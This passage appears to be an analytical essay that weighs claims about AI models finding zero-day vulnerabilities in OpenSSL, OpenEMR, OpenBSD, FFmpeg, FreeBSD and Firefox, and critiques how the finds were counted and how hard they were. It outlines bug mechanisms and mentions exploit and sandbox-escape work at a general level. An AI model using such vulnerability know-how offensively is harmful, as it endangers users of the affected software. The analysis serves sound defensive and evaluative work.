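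In *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days*, Fort lists both the 20 OpenSSL records and the 38 OpenEMR records as evidence of results "at scale". In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, he puts the company's total finds at "200+ CVEs" and cites a ranking by UC Berkeley's Vulnerability Initiative that placed AISLE first for total confirmed vulnerabilities. In a total like this, OpenEMR, a medical records application, contributes almost twice as much as OpenSSL.

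Of the 38 OpenEMR flaws, 24 were missing or incorrect access checks. A web application consists of many separate pages and functions, each of which has to check whether the user may see or change a given record. Many of OpenEMR's functions accepted a patient or document ID from the user without checking whether that user had any right to the record.

Finding these flaws mostly means going through the functions and asking the same question of each one. A patient reader can do this, but an application as large as OpenEMR has many functions, and people get tired. An AI analyser has the advantage of not tiring, but the number of flaws it finds depends heavily on how many functions the developers wrote and how consistently they forgot the check.

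None of these access flaws makes the program crash, so even ten years of fuzzing would probably have left all 24 in place.

Finding some of the OpenEMR flaws took more than a checklist. One function returned care-team data for every patient, even when the request was restricted to a single patient. The filtering code worked, but the framework applied it only to classes that carried a particular marker, and the developers had left the marker off this one. Nothing in the faulty class looks wrong, so a reader can notice the flaw only by knowing how the framework decides what to filter.

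Of AISLE's 20 finds in OpenSSL, 16 are memory or pointer errors. Typically, the library reads an unusually malformed file or message, then writes past the end of a buffer or follows an invalid pointer. Fuzzing is meant to catch these errors, so each one that survived points to a gap in the earlier fuzzing, unlike a missing access check in OpenEMR.

Repetition also slightly inflates the OpenSSL count. Three of the January flaws come from the same omission in different parts of the code, which use a value without checking its type. OpenSSL issued a CVE record for each.

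The severity labels aren't a common scale for comparing the flaws either. OpenSSL grades by its own policy, which considers how rare the necessary conditions are. It gave a "low" rating to the flaw that both AISLE and Anthropic reported, because the flaw affects only certain processors and can at worst cause a crash. According to Fort, the US National Vulnerability Database scored the same flaw 9.1 out of 10, which counts as critical. Comparing OpenEMR's 15 "high" flaws with OpenSSL's one therefore largely means comparing two grading systems.

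### Well-searched library, less-searched corners

OpenSSL's reputation applies to the library as a whole, but the finds cluster in particular parts of it. They are therefore weaker evidence of skill than they seem when compared with the finds in OpenEMR, which may look like just an easy target.

Only two of the twelve January flaws are in the code that sets up encrypted connections, the part that most people mean when they call OpenSSL heavily scrutinised. Four are in the code that handles PKCS#12, a file format for storing private keys, and Mraz notes that applications seldom accept such files from strangers. Others are in the code for a timestamping protocol that few people use and in a command-line tool. Fort himself describes the code containing one of the flaws found in 2025 as rarely used.

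Some of OpenSSL's code is also newer than the project's reputation. None of AISLE's first three finds affected BoringSSL, Google's separate version of OpenSSL, which split off in 2014 (BoringSSL, 2025). Google had removed the faulty code in one case, and OpenSSL's developers had added it after the split in the other two. According to BoringSSL's *OpenSSL Advisory* (2026), two of AISLE's April finds also did not affect BoringSSL because the faulty code was added after the split. Five of the twelve January flaws affected only OpenSSL 3.0 or later, so years of review of older versions could not have caught them.

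The one flaw rated "high" is in this newer code. OpenSSL copied a value from an incoming message into a fixed-size buffer without checking that it would fit. Programmers have known about this mistake for decades, and auditors routinely look for it. Its survival suggests that few people or fuzzers had examined that part of the library closely, although reviewers may instead have been careless.

On the other hand, Fort dates three of the January flaws to between 1998 and 2000, so auditors and fuzzers had missed them for decades. Another flaw left the last few bytes of some messages unencrypted without causing a crash, and one of the 2025 finds leaked information only through tiny differences in timing. Finds like these are better evidence of skill than the total of 20.

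Most of the 20 are rated "low" partly because bugs that appear only on rare hardware or in odd configurations are more likely to escape earlier searches and less likely to hurt anyone. The bugs left in well-searched code therefore tend to be less harmful as well as harder to find.

### Popularity and scrutiny

Readers can look up who has searched OpenSSL for vulnerabilities and when. Most software has no comparable record, and announcements often describe a target by how many people use it.

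Infosecurity Magazine reports that the security firm Forescout found four zero-days in OpenNDS while testing 50 AI models on vulnerability research. OpenNDS is a widely deployed program that shows a login page to people joining a Wi-Fi network. Its wide deployment is little indication of how hard the flaws were to find. But Forescout's staff had already analysed some of the code by hand, and one of the four flaws was in a part where they had found nothing.

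That single flaw is more informative than the other three because the code is known to have been searched before, so n in the yield model is at least one. How strongly the earlier search counts as evidence depends on how long the staff spent on the code and what they were looking for. An analyst who reads a program to understand one feature can easily miss an unrelated bug nearby. Forescout also already knew the program, which may have helped it direct the models and judge their reports.

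In October 2024, the company Protect AI released Vulnhuntr, a tool that uses a language model to trace remote user input through Python programs. The company chose projects by their GitHub stars and announced more than a dozen zero-days in projects with more than 10,000 stars each. The result was important because it was an early case of a language model finding real flaws in real projects. The star counts, which measure popularity, also made the projects sound like difficult targets.

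Stars and download counts are poor measures of how much review a project's code has had. A star is a bookmark, and someone who adds one has probably read the project's description and perhaps tried the software, but usually hasn't read the code. A new project can collect thousands of stars within months, long before anyone has audited it or written a fuzzing harness. Many downloads come from automated systems, which install a package again each time they build a program that depends on it.

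The number of users indicates how much damage a flaw could do, but a widely used project can have had little security review. AISLE says OpenEMR reaches more than 100,000 medical providers and 200 million patients, but hardly any of them look for missing access checks in its code. The SAML library that xclow3n searched also had many users and was unreviewed.

A program with millions of users is more likely to attract bug hunters, and a large company that depends on it may pay for an audit. But popularity is only loosely related to scrutiny, so a project's star count can't replace a record of actual searches. Repeated reports of the same flaw are a better sign of scrutiny. When six parties report the same OpenSSL flaw within 45 days, many people are almost certainly searching that code. Unlike a star count, the reports also show when they were searching.

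### Why easy targets still matter

The OpenEMR work is just as valuable to patients even if finding the flaws took little skill. An attacker who wants medical records will usually take the easiest way in. If that is an old web application with missing access checks, the flaws in that application are the ones that matter.

Several of the flaws AISLE found in OpenEMR could have caused direct harm. Patients could plant code that would run in a clinician's browser, and those using the online portal could forge a provider's signature. By contrast, an OpenSSL flaw from April, found by another company, requires a 32-bit machine and a certificate of more than a gigabyte. OpenSSL runs on far more computers, but almost none of them would meet those conditions.

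In the yield model's worked example, the weak finder did almost as well as the strong one on untouched code. That is bad news for anyone assessing risk, because it means a weak attacker can find most of what a strong one can. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Rik Ferguson, a Forescout executive, as saying that the models in the firm's tests are "widely available", and running the firm's basic tasks with one open-source model cost less than $0.70 in total. Results on little-reviewed software help show what people with such tools could already do.

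A count of vulnerabilities is only a rough measure of harm. Both critical database flaws that SecurityWeek describes require the attacker to be logged in, which is some protection, though perhaps not much in a system that gives patients logins. OpenEMR released most of the fixes on 11 February, about four weeks after AISLE's first reports. After that, a clinic's risk depended mainly on whether it had installed the update.

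## Old bugs in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and FreeBSD

Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 with a technical report that explained three old bugs in detail. One had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years, one in the video library FFmpeg for 16 and one in the operating system FreeBSD for 17. OpenBSD has a reputation for security and FFmpeg for heavy testing. As with OpenSSL, though, these reputations apply to large codebases, parts of which may have had little review.

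Carlini and colleagues used the same procedure each time. They put the program and its source code in an isolated container and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. In each run, the model focused on a different file. It had first rated the files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs, and the runs started with the most likely ones. Nobody intervened after the first prompt.

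### The argument for audited targets

Set out in full, Carlini and colleagues' argument for testing on heavily audited code has four steps:

1. People audit these codebases frequently.
2. So almost all the trivial bugs in them are gone.
3. So the bugs that remain are hard to find.
4. So finding one is a good test of a model's ability.

The evidence that these projects are audited often is about each project as a whole, and its quality varies. For FFmpeg, Carlini and colleagues cite extensive fuzzing and research papers on how to fuzz media libraries. For OpenBSD, they cite its reputation, including the opening words of its Wikipedia article. They cite nothing specific for FreeBSD.

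Even frequent audits can leave trivial bugs in parts of the code that auditors never read. If audits have removed almost all the trivial bugs, quite a few can still remain in a codebase of millions of lines. In the earlier worked example, after five searches the weak finder would still find, on average, about five easy bugs and only one hard one.

The remaining bugs are by definition unreported, but that may be because nobody looked. Their being unreported therefore doesn't support Carlini and colleagues' claim that they are hard to find "almost by definition".

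Finding a hard bug is evidence of ability, but it doesn't show how one model compares with another. According to the same report, Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 found high- and critical-severity flaws almost everywhere the team looked. If so, finding a serious bug in an audited project was no longer rare by April 2026. To compare two models, researchers need to give both the same targets and effort, as Anthropic did in a separate test on OSS-Fuzz projects. Carlini and colleagues give no such comparison for finding bugs in OpenBSD, FFmpeg or FreeBSD.

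The argument works for a bug if people had searched that part of the code with methods that could have found it. The three bugs differ a lot in this respect.

### OpenBSD's networking code

TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, numbers the data it sends so the receiver can acknowledge what has arrived. An extension called selective acknowledgement (SACK) lets the receiver report gaps, so the sender can resend only the missing pieces. OpenBSD added SACK in 1998. Its code checked that the end of the reported range was plausible but didn't check the start.

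The omission is normally harmless. But the numbers are 32 bits long and wrap around to zero, so the code compares two of them wrongly if they are about two billion apart. A start that far away could satisfy two conditions that should exclude each other. When it did, the kernel followed a null pointer and crashed.

A reviewer would have seen a missing check that did no harm and a crash that apparently could not happen, and had to connect the two through the wraparound to find the flaw. Plura points out in *OpenBSD 7.9* that random testing had little chance of finding it either. Niels Provos, who committed the SACK code and its bug in November 1998, later narrowed the trigger to two sequence numbers out of 4.3 billion. A test that picked numbers at random would need about two billion attempts, on average, to hit one.

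Provos writes on the blog of the internet registry APNIC that he then had Claude Opus 4.6 write a fuzzer for that one function, and the fuzzer ran through the possible inputs in seconds. Ordinary fuzzing could therefore have exposed the bug quickly once somebody targeted this function, but Provos already knew which function to target.

So the function had probably received little targeted testing. The extensive early audit that Ozment and Schechter describe predates the SACK code. OpenBSD's slogan, "Only two remote holes in the default install", counts known holes and doesn't measure how closely anyone examined a particular function. But the patch from OpenBSD (2026) applies to revision 1.434 of the file, so developers had edited it hundreds of times. Those edits were not audits, but many competent people had read at least parts of the file.

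### FFmpeg's H.264 decoder

H.264, one of the most widely used video formats, divides each frame into one or more slices. FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to. The table can hold numbers only up to 65,535, and FFmpeg uses 65,535 to mean "no slice yet". The slice counter has no such limit, so in a frame with 65,536 slices, the last one is also numbered 65,535. The decoder then treats a nonexistent part of the picture as belonging to that slice and writes a few bytes outside its memory.

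Real video uses a handful of slices per frame, and fuzzing is unlikely to produce thousands. Many fuzzers alter sample files and keep the versions that make the program run new lines of code. A frame with eleven slices runs the same lines as one with ten, so the fuzzer doesn't keep the version with the extra slice. H.264 also encodes values in a way that depends on earlier ones, so a random change usually garbles everything after it. Fuzzers also tend to favour small files, which can't hold 65,536 slices.

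PiunikaWeb (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without exposing the bug. In the yield model, n was very large but q was practically zero. Human reviewers also missed the bug, including in 2010, when a refactor turned a harmless mistake from 2003 into a vulnerability.

Of the three bugs, this one best fits the argument for choosing audited targets. People had tested this line of code heavily, and the bug survived because it was hard for their methods to detect.

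Some of the other bugs the model found in FFmpeg are in code that is used much less. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-RXSADDFE · ffmpeg/ffmpeg* describes a flaw in the decoder for GoToMeeting recordings, and Anthropic's *ANT-2026-4YJK1P9J · ffmpeg/ffmpeg* describes one in the reader for DHAV, a surveillance-camera format. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-8E67XSC7 · ffmpeg/ffmpeg* describes a third, in a minor audio decoder. Three separate fuzzing runs reproduced that bug, so it probably survived because nobody had fuzzed the decoder for long. An outside security firm rated all three bugs "high", a greater severity than Anthropic claims for the H.264 bug.

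### FreeBSD's file server

The FreeBSD flaw is in code that authenticates computers connecting to its NFS file server. The code copies up to 400 bytes from an incoming message into a buffer with 96 bytes free. The most serious of AISLE's OpenSSL finds involves the same basic mistake, and Carlini and colleagues themselves call the FreeBSD flaw relatively straightforward.

They suggest that the bug lasted 17 years because people skip some files on the assumption that "obviously someone would have checked that before". A model can read those files too, using little compute. This is a good reason to run models over old code, but if people skipped the files, that undermines the claim that bugs that survive in old code must be hard to find. Finding this bug mainly shows that the search was thorough.

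Other evidence suggests that this component had little review. FreeBSD's description, reproduced in OpenCVE's *Remote code execution via RPCSEC_GSS packet validation*, says the kernel is vulnerable only while a particular module is loaded, so machines without that module never run the faulty code. Fort's *System Over Model* reports two more bugs in the same component, one of which was there because the component lacked a 2017 fix prompted by the static analyser Coverity.

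### Runs, costs and gaps

Carlini and colleagues give more detail about effort than AISLE did for OpenSSL and OpenEMR, at least for two of the three targets.

| | OpenBSD | FFmpeg | FreeBSD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs | About 1,000 | Several hundred | Not stated |
| Cost | Under $20,000 | About $10,000 | Not stated |
| Other results | Several dozen findings | Several important vulnerabilities | Further reports in progress |
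| Severity of the showcased bug | Remote crash | Not critical, hard to exploit | High, full control of the machine |

For FreeBSD, they say only that the model spent several hours scanning hundreds of files.

The run that found the SACK bug cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody can tell beforehand which run will succeed. If one run in a thousand finds the bug, a buyer should expect to pay for about a thousand runs, which would cost close to $20,000. That total overstates the cost of finding this one bug, since the same money also paid for several dozen other findings.

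The published total doesn't show how hard the bug was for the model to find. It would be more useful to know how many of the thousand runs examined the SACK file and how many of those found the bug. If every run on that file succeeded, the bug was easy for the model and most of the money was spent searching the rest of OpenBSD. If only one in thirty did, the bug was hard to find even when the model was looking in the right place.

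Anthropic's account also omits any projects that the team searched at similar depth with little or no result. The showcased bugs come from thousands of findings, and maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of them. Anthropic describes only patched flaws in detail, so the choice of examples depended partly on which maintainers released patches fastest.

Two of the three bugs are of modest severity. After a thousand runs, the most critical OpenBSD finding was a crash, and according to Plura the project issued the patch as a "reliability fix". This probably supports OpenBSD's reputation more than it damages it. The FreeBSD flaw is much more serious, and both Claude and the maintainer rated it "high", according to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN · freebsd/freebsd-src*. Accounts differ on who could exploit it. Carlini and colleagues say that anyone on the internet could take control of the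 server, while OpenCVE describes "an authenticated user" running code in the kernel.

Claude's severity ratings seem fairly reliable. Outside contractors gave exactly the same grade in 89% of the 198 reports they reviewed. One exception is the FFmpeg subtitle flaw in Anthropic's *ANT-2026-TJ0ZJHM6 · ffmpeg/ffmpeg*, which Claude rated "critical" and the outside firm rated "medium".

### Small models and the missing search

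These bugs are weaker evidence of Mythos's ability if small, cheap models can find them too. AISLE tested this within days. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight models the faulty FreeBSD function and explained where its data came from. All eight found the overflow, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD function was harder, even with a hint to consider wraparound. One model worked out the whole flaw, another worked out part of it, and a third classed the code as robust. Fort did not test the FFmpeg bug.

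On 9 April, at a reader's suggestion, AISLE gave the corrected FreeBSD function to six of the models, three times each. Only one recognised every time that the code was safe, and three reported a vulnerability every time. This makes the perfect score on the original FreeBSD test less impressive, because a model that calls all code vulnerable would also have achieved it.

Critics' more basic objection was that AISLE had already done the searching for the small models. The Hacker News commenter johnfn compared Mythos's task to searching a whole continent for gold, and the small models' task to searching one acre that AISLE had chosen. The commenter predicted that a small model run on all of FreeBSD would find the bug, but would also raise so many false alarms that the bug would be hard to pick out. Fort had acknowledged the problem in his caveats, calling the results an upper bound on what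 these models could do without help.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) measured how much the isolation helped. Semgrep ran five models eight times each on the complete files containing the two bugs. The models reported the correct function as their main finding in only one of 40 runs on the OpenBSD file and two of 40 on the FreeBSD file. When given only the faulty FreeBSD function, the three flagship models identified the nature of the bug every time.

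Even when a model is given the right file, the result depends heavily on how the tool divides the work. In Semgrep's whole-file test, Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD bug in all eight runs. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reports that the same model found it in all three runs. Vidoc had also chosen the right file in advance, but its system had the model split the file into chunks and gave each chunk to a separate agent. Neither of the two models Vidoc tested fully reproduced the FFmpeg bug. AISLE, Semgrep and Vidoc all sell security tools, so each had a reason to emphasise the system around the model.

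AISLE then tried the search itself, using a simple scanner Fort built that sends every file to a cheap model. He ran it over the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines. Hundreds of candidates passed the automatic checks. AISLE reviewed the top 30 to 40 more closely and reported several real bugs, including the two in the NFS component. FreeBSD's NFS maintainer confirmed at least one of those. Model charges for this scan, a similar one of OpenBSD and all the related tests came to under $100, excluding the reviewers' time. Fort contrasts this with the "tens of thousands of dollars" Anthropic quoted, but Anthropic gave no figure for FreeBSD.

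This reply answers much of the objection, because it shows that a cheap model can search an entire kernel and find real bugs that nobody had reported. It does not show that such a model would have found the showcased bugs in a full search. Fort tested six models on just the file containing the NFS flaw, and five found it in at least two of three attempts. He doesn't report whether the flaw would have ranked among the 30 to 40 candidates that people reviewed. For OpenBSD, he reports some candidate bugs but doesn't claim to have found the SACK flaw again.

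An independent test supports both Fort and johnfn. In *System Over Model, Tested*, the researcher clearbluejar ran AISLE's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open models, and neither run reported the NFS flaw. Repeated runs on the file containing the flaw found it most of the time. But in one of the original runs, the scanner marked 30 findings as valid, and clearbluejar read them all and found only one real defect. An extra step that checked whether an attacker could reach the faulty code cut the 30 to five.

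Provos's work extends the case beyond FreeBSD. His system, which splits an investigation among several agents, first identified the SACK bug with Claude Sonnet 4.6 after he had pointed it at the old code. Confirming the crash took Opus 4.6 and some manual steering. Later versions found previously unreported vulnerabilities and other significant bugs in four widely used open-source projects, including an 18-year-old flaw found by the open model GLM 5.1. He puts the cost at $30 to $150 per investigation with Anthropic's models, but doesn't say how many investigations found nothing. He is also withholding the projects' names until the fixes are out, so outsiders can't yet check his statement in APNIC that all four had been through years of fuzzing and security review.

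### FreeBSD's April advisories

FreeBSD published eight security advisories in April 2026, and its release engineering lead, Colin Percival, wrote that AI had found six of the issues. In the credits that Fort reproduces, three are attributed to AISLE and two to Anthropic. Fort says AISLE "matches" Anthropic at three each, but his count for Anthropic includes the NFS flaw, which FreeBSD had announced in March. AISLE dates its three discoveries to 13 April, six days after Anthropic's announcement, and says one was more than 20 years old.

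Percival had also asked people who report security issues to open-source projects to state whether they used AI to find them, and preferably which model. Fort dates the request to 14 April. Percival explained that he wanted maintainers to know what AI could do so they could consider using the same tools, and that he did not want to filter out such reports.

Public credits often don't show which model found a bug, or whether AI was used at all. FreeBSD (2026) credits the NFS flaw to "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic" without naming the model. In *Two more FreeBSD security fixes out of Anthropic Claude*, the developer cracauer@ could not tell whether two later finds with the same credit came from Mythos or a public model. AISLE's credits name only an employee, as they did for OpenSSL, although the reports themselves may have mentioned AI. Percival did not ask about effort, so a reporter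 could answer him fully without saying how many runs a discovery took.

### Neglected code or better tools

An old bug may turn up because its component was neglected or because new tools made it easy to find. Neglect is the better explanation if a competent reader or a well-aimed fuzzer would have found the bug years ago. If people had already tried those methods on the code and failed, the new tools deserve more of the credit.

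By this test, the FreeBSD flaw looks like neglect. The missing check is visible to anyone who reads the function with security in mind, and small models recognise it easily. A few people may have read the function and missed the problem, since a mistake looks more obvious once someone has pointed it out. The FFmpeg flaw is the opposite case, because fuzzers had run the line millions of times and later attempts with public models came close to finding it but failed. *Detecting a 21-Year-Old FFmpeg Vulnerability Using LLM-Augmented Datalog Analysis* (tosanjay) did detect it after the disclosure, but used a language model together with a formal reasoning system.

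The OpenBSD flaw is somewhere in between. A fuzzer written for the affected function would have exposed it, but someone first had to suspect that function. Several recent models dismissed the problem even when given the code.

The two explanations also overlap. Code like FreeBSD's NFS authentication was neglected because paying experts to review it was expensive, and models can now give every file a first reading cheaply. Many bugs that were always easy to recognise are then found. Before Anthropic announced Mythos, the security firm Praetorian had reported roughly eight vulnerabilities to FreeBSD, which fixed one of them in February 2026. AISLE's scan of the kernel also found a memory bug about 26 years old, and in later tests on the same file, all six models found it in at least two of three attempts. FreeBSD was still assessing the bug's severity, but the ease of finding it shows that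 the kernel still contained trivial bugs.

FFmpeg also had plenty of bugs left to find. In August 2026, four months after Anthropic described its several hundred runs on FFmpeg, AISLE announced six high and critical vulnerabilities in the library, including a stack overflow that had been in the code for 19 years.

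## Firefox searched by successive models

Three AI models searched the Firefox browser in 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in January, its Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber by November. Because the target was the same, differences in the number of vulnerabilities found should be better evidence about the models than a comparison of results from OpenSSL and OpenEMR. But Firefox is large enough that two searches can cover quite different code, and the teams running the models used different methods and counted vulnerabilities differently.

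Anthropic chose Firefox because it considered the browser one of the best-tested open-source projects in the world, and the record mostly supports that. Mozilla's internal red team attacks Firefox, until recently mainly by fuzzing. Staff also inspect code by hand, and Mozilla runs a bug bounty. The Pwn2Own hacking contest in 2025 exposed two zero-days, which Mozilla fixed quickly, according to its *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026).

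Before 2026, Mozilla ran GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 over high-risk code, but says they produced too many false alarms to use at scale. So by January 2026, Firefox had been searched for many years by people and fuzzers but hardly at all by AI. In a typical month of 2025, Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs.

### Three searches and their units

Anthropic's staff first asked Opus 4.6 to find published vulnerabilities in old versions of Firefox. It found a high percentage of them, but some may have been in its training data, so the staff switched to the current version. They started with the JavaScript engine, which runs the programs in web pages, because they could analyse it separately from the rest of the browser. The model reported a memory flaw after twenty minutes. While the researchers were checking and reporting it, the model produced fifty more inputs that crashed the engine.

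A Mozilla researcher then encouraged Anthropic to send everything in bulk, even crashes that might have no security implications. Anthropic sent 112 reports after scanning nearly 6,000 C++ files. Carlini and colleagues state that all 112 were true positives, meaning real bugs, but only 22 were vulnerabilities. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude AI uncovers over 100 security vulnerabilities in Firefox* correctly describes the other 90 as "additional bugs" in its text, although its headline calls them all vulnerabilities.

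Mozilla ran the second search itself, using an early version of Mythos Preview, and found 271 vulnerabilities, which it fixed in Firefox 150. OpenAI's researchers ran the third search and found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities that Mozilla rated "high", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber to find and fix security flaws* reports that OpenAI also showed 30 other Firefox issues were more severe than previously reported. That finding is useful, but the 30 issues were already known, so they aren't zero-days.

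| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Cyber |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who ran the search | Anthropic | Mozilla | OpenAI |
| Date | Two weeks in January 2026 | Fixes released 21 April 2026 | Announced 5 November 2026 |
| Vulnerabilities | 22 | 271 | 81 high, others not reported |
| High, moderate, low | 14, 7, 1 | 180, 80, 11 | 81, not reported, not reported |
| Code searched | JavaScript engine, then other areas | Files and functions chosen by staff and automated signals | Not reported |
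| Runs and cost | Not stated | Not stated | Not reported |
| CVE records | One for each vulnerability | Three, shared with 45 other bugs | Not reported |

The dates and severity split for Opus 4.6 come from The Hacker News (2026). Since OpenAI's figure covers only high-severity flaws, the three comparable numbers are 14, 180 and 81.

Counting CVE records instead of vulnerabilities would make Opus 4.6 look about seven times as productive as Mythos. Mozilla groups bugs into shared records only when its own staff find them. Anthropic was an outsider in January, so each of the 22 vulnerabilities Opus 4.6 found received its own record. The 271 from Mythos went into three grouped records, which cover 154, 55 and 107 bugs.

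Credits in the advisories can also mislead. For Firefox 150, Mozilla (2026) credits one of the individual records to seven Anthropic employees "using Claude". That release has three such records, all from Anthropic's earlier reports, so none is among the 271. A week later, Firefox 150.0.1 fixed more bugs that Mythos had found, but Mozilla (2026) credits the grouped record in that advisory to three people and the Mozilla Fuzzing Team, without mentioning a model.

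Counting rules also affect Anthropic's best-known comparison, that the 14 high-severity vulnerabilities it found were equal to almost a fifth of those fixed in Firefox in 2025. Anthropic says its total of 22 vulnerabilities was more than were reported in any single month of 2025, yet Mozilla's chart shows 20 to 30 security fixes in each of those months. Anthropic probably counted CVE records, which can each cover dozens of internal bugs, while Mozilla counted bugs. Mozilla's chart implies 240 to 360 security bugs for the year. If about two-thirds were high-severity, as in both 2026 batches, Anthropic's 14 would equal 6% to 9% of the year's high-severity total.

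### From 22 to 271

The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* notes that Mythos found "more than twelve times as many" vulnerabilities as Opus 4.6. The arithmetic is right, and both counts are for the same browser. But to attribute the increase to the model, we would need to know that the two searches covered similar components, used similar numbers of runs and amounts of human help, and counted vulnerabilities by the same rules.

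The counting rules are the smallest problem if we count bugs instead of CVE records. Mozilla graded the severity of both batches, and the share rated "high" barely changed, from 64% in the first to 66% in the second. So Mozilla didn't reach 271 by adding many trivial flaws. We can't infer that the later bugs were equally hard to find, because Mozilla grades severity mostly by the type of crash.

Human help clearly differed from one search to the next. Mozilla built its own pipeline on top of its fuzzing infrastructure after fixing the first bugs Anthropic sent. The pipeline gives each of many virtual machines one file to search, then removes duplicates and passes the results to the engineers, who had tuned its prompts and logic by watching early runs. Mozilla attributes the improvement in AI bug reports to more capable models and its own much better techniques for using them.

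Mozilla also searched for ways out of the sandbox, the restricted process in which Firefox displays a website. Anthropic may not have looked for these in January. Mozilla's first experiments with the pipeline, which used Opus 4.6, looked for such escapes and let the model assume that an attacker already controls the sandboxed process. Mozilla later published twelve sample reports from Mythos and other models, and five of them describe all or part of a sandbox escape. Mozilla calls its selection "somewhat arbitrary", so the true share could be quite different. If Anthropic's search mostly skipped such bugs, part of the rise from 22 to 271 comes from looking for an extra kind of flaw.

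The number of runs could matter even more, and neither company has published it. Suppose one run on a file has a 5% chance of finding a particular bug. Twenty independent runs would find it with probability 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Across many such bugs, the expected number found would be nearly thirteen times as high with the same model.

Mozilla's monthly counts of security fixes are better evidence of a stronger model than the two headline counts. Mozilla had already run Opus 4.6 through its own pipeline and found what it calls "an impressive amount" of unknown vulnerabilities, yet its fixes from all sources came to only 60 to 70 a month in February and March. In April there were 423. Mozilla attributes 271 of these to Mythos in Firefox 150, roughly 37 to Mythos in other releases, and roughly another 37 to other models in the same pipeline. Mythos therefore accounts for about eight times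 as many of April's fixes as the other models combined.

This comparison keeps the pipeline and the team the same, but perhaps not the effort. Mozilla was running more and more jobs in parallel during these months, and once it had Mythos, it had little reason to keep spending as much on older models. Its engineers say that a better model improves every stage of the pipeline, from finding a possible bug to building a test case and explaining the problem. They saw the models at work and their account is credible, but they give no figures.

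In another test, Carlini and colleagues held the target constant. They gave Mythos the vulnerabilities that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine and asked it to turn them into working attacks. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Carlini and colleagues report 181 successes for Mythos. The choice of target can't explain that gap. However, the test measured the ability to exploit known bugs. Anthropic had concluded in March that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding bugs than exploiting them, so Mythos's lead in finding them may be far smaller.

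Mythos is probably better at finding bugs than Opus 4.6. The ratio of 271 to 22 is a poor estimate of how much better, because it also reflects Mozilla's pipeline, a wider search and an unknown number of extra runs.

### What the first fixes did to later counts

Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox, and Mythos later found 271. If Mythos had searched a different browser, the higher number might only mean that the other browser had more bugs. But Mozilla had already fixed the Firefox bugs that were easiest for Opus 4.6 to find. A model with the same chance of finding each bug, making the same number of runs over the same files, should therefore have found fewer than 22. This makes the rise better evidence of a change in the search than an equally large rise on fresh code, though it doesn't show whether the model or the pipeline changed.

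The earlier fixes also put Mythos at a fairly small disadvantage. If Mozilla had left the first 22 vulnerabilities in place, Mythos could have found at most 22 more, for a total of 293. Even if Mozilla had fixed nothing in February and March, the total would probably not have exceeded about 410. The fixes make the increase from 22 to 271 slightly more impressive, but most of the 271 would already have been in the code when Opus 4.6 searched it in January.

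Earlier AI searches of Firefox matter much more for GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI announced the model more than six months after Mozilla had fixed 180 high-severity vulnerabilities in one release, and Mozilla had kept searching with AI in the meantime. Brian Grinstead, a senior Firefox engineer quoted by Help Net Security, says GPT-6 Cyber found flaws in Firefox after "further hardening with multiple generations of frontier models".

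Mythos found 180 high-severity bugs in Firefox and GPT-6 Cyber later found 81, but GPT-6 Cyber may still have been better at finding them. Let N be the number of high-severity bugs in Firefox just before Mozilla fixed the ones Mythos found. If we ignore new code and Mozilla's other fixes, GPT-6 Cyber found its 81 among the remaining N − 180. It therefore found a larger share of the bugs available to it than Mythos did if N was below about 327, and a smaller share if N was above that. N is unknown, but on these assumptions it was at least 261, the sum of the two counts.

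The share of bugs each model found isn't quite a fair measure either, because the bugs Mythos missed were probably harder to find than the ones it caught. GPT-6 Cyber could have found a smaller share and still be the stronger model.

Firefox's developers kept changing the browser between April and November, which makes the comparison less favourable to GPT-6 Cyber. Some of the 81 flaws that "earlier AI testing missed", according to Help Net Security's headline, may be in code that didn't exist when Mozilla ran Mythos. Dating each flaw, as Ozment and Schechter did for OpenBSD, would settle that. Mozilla could also run Mythos again on the version that OpenAI searched. If Mythos found most of the 81, the increase would be due more to new code or extra effort than to a better model.

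International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* notes that independent verification of the model's results is limited. The Firefox figure is better supported than most of OpenAI's numbers, because Mozilla graded the bugs and shipped fixes for them. Help Net Security says Mozilla has fixed "many" of them, while ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* implies it has fixed all 81. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) repeats a report, which it did not check, that Mozilla credited OpenAI in the advisory for Firefox 159. If Mozilla followed its usual practice for bugs found by outsiders, readers should be able to count these bugs individually, which they can't do for the 271.

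### How a hardened browser can hold hundreds of bugs

Calling Firefox "hardened" conflates measures that reduce the number of bugs in the code with measures that limit the damage an attacker can do with a bug but don't remove it.

Fuzzing and the programming language Rust belong to the first kind. Rust prevents many common memory errors, but it doesn't prevent every class of flaw. Mozilla was early in developing and adopting Rust, but much of Firefox is still in C++, and Mozilla says it can't stop everything to rewrite decades of code.

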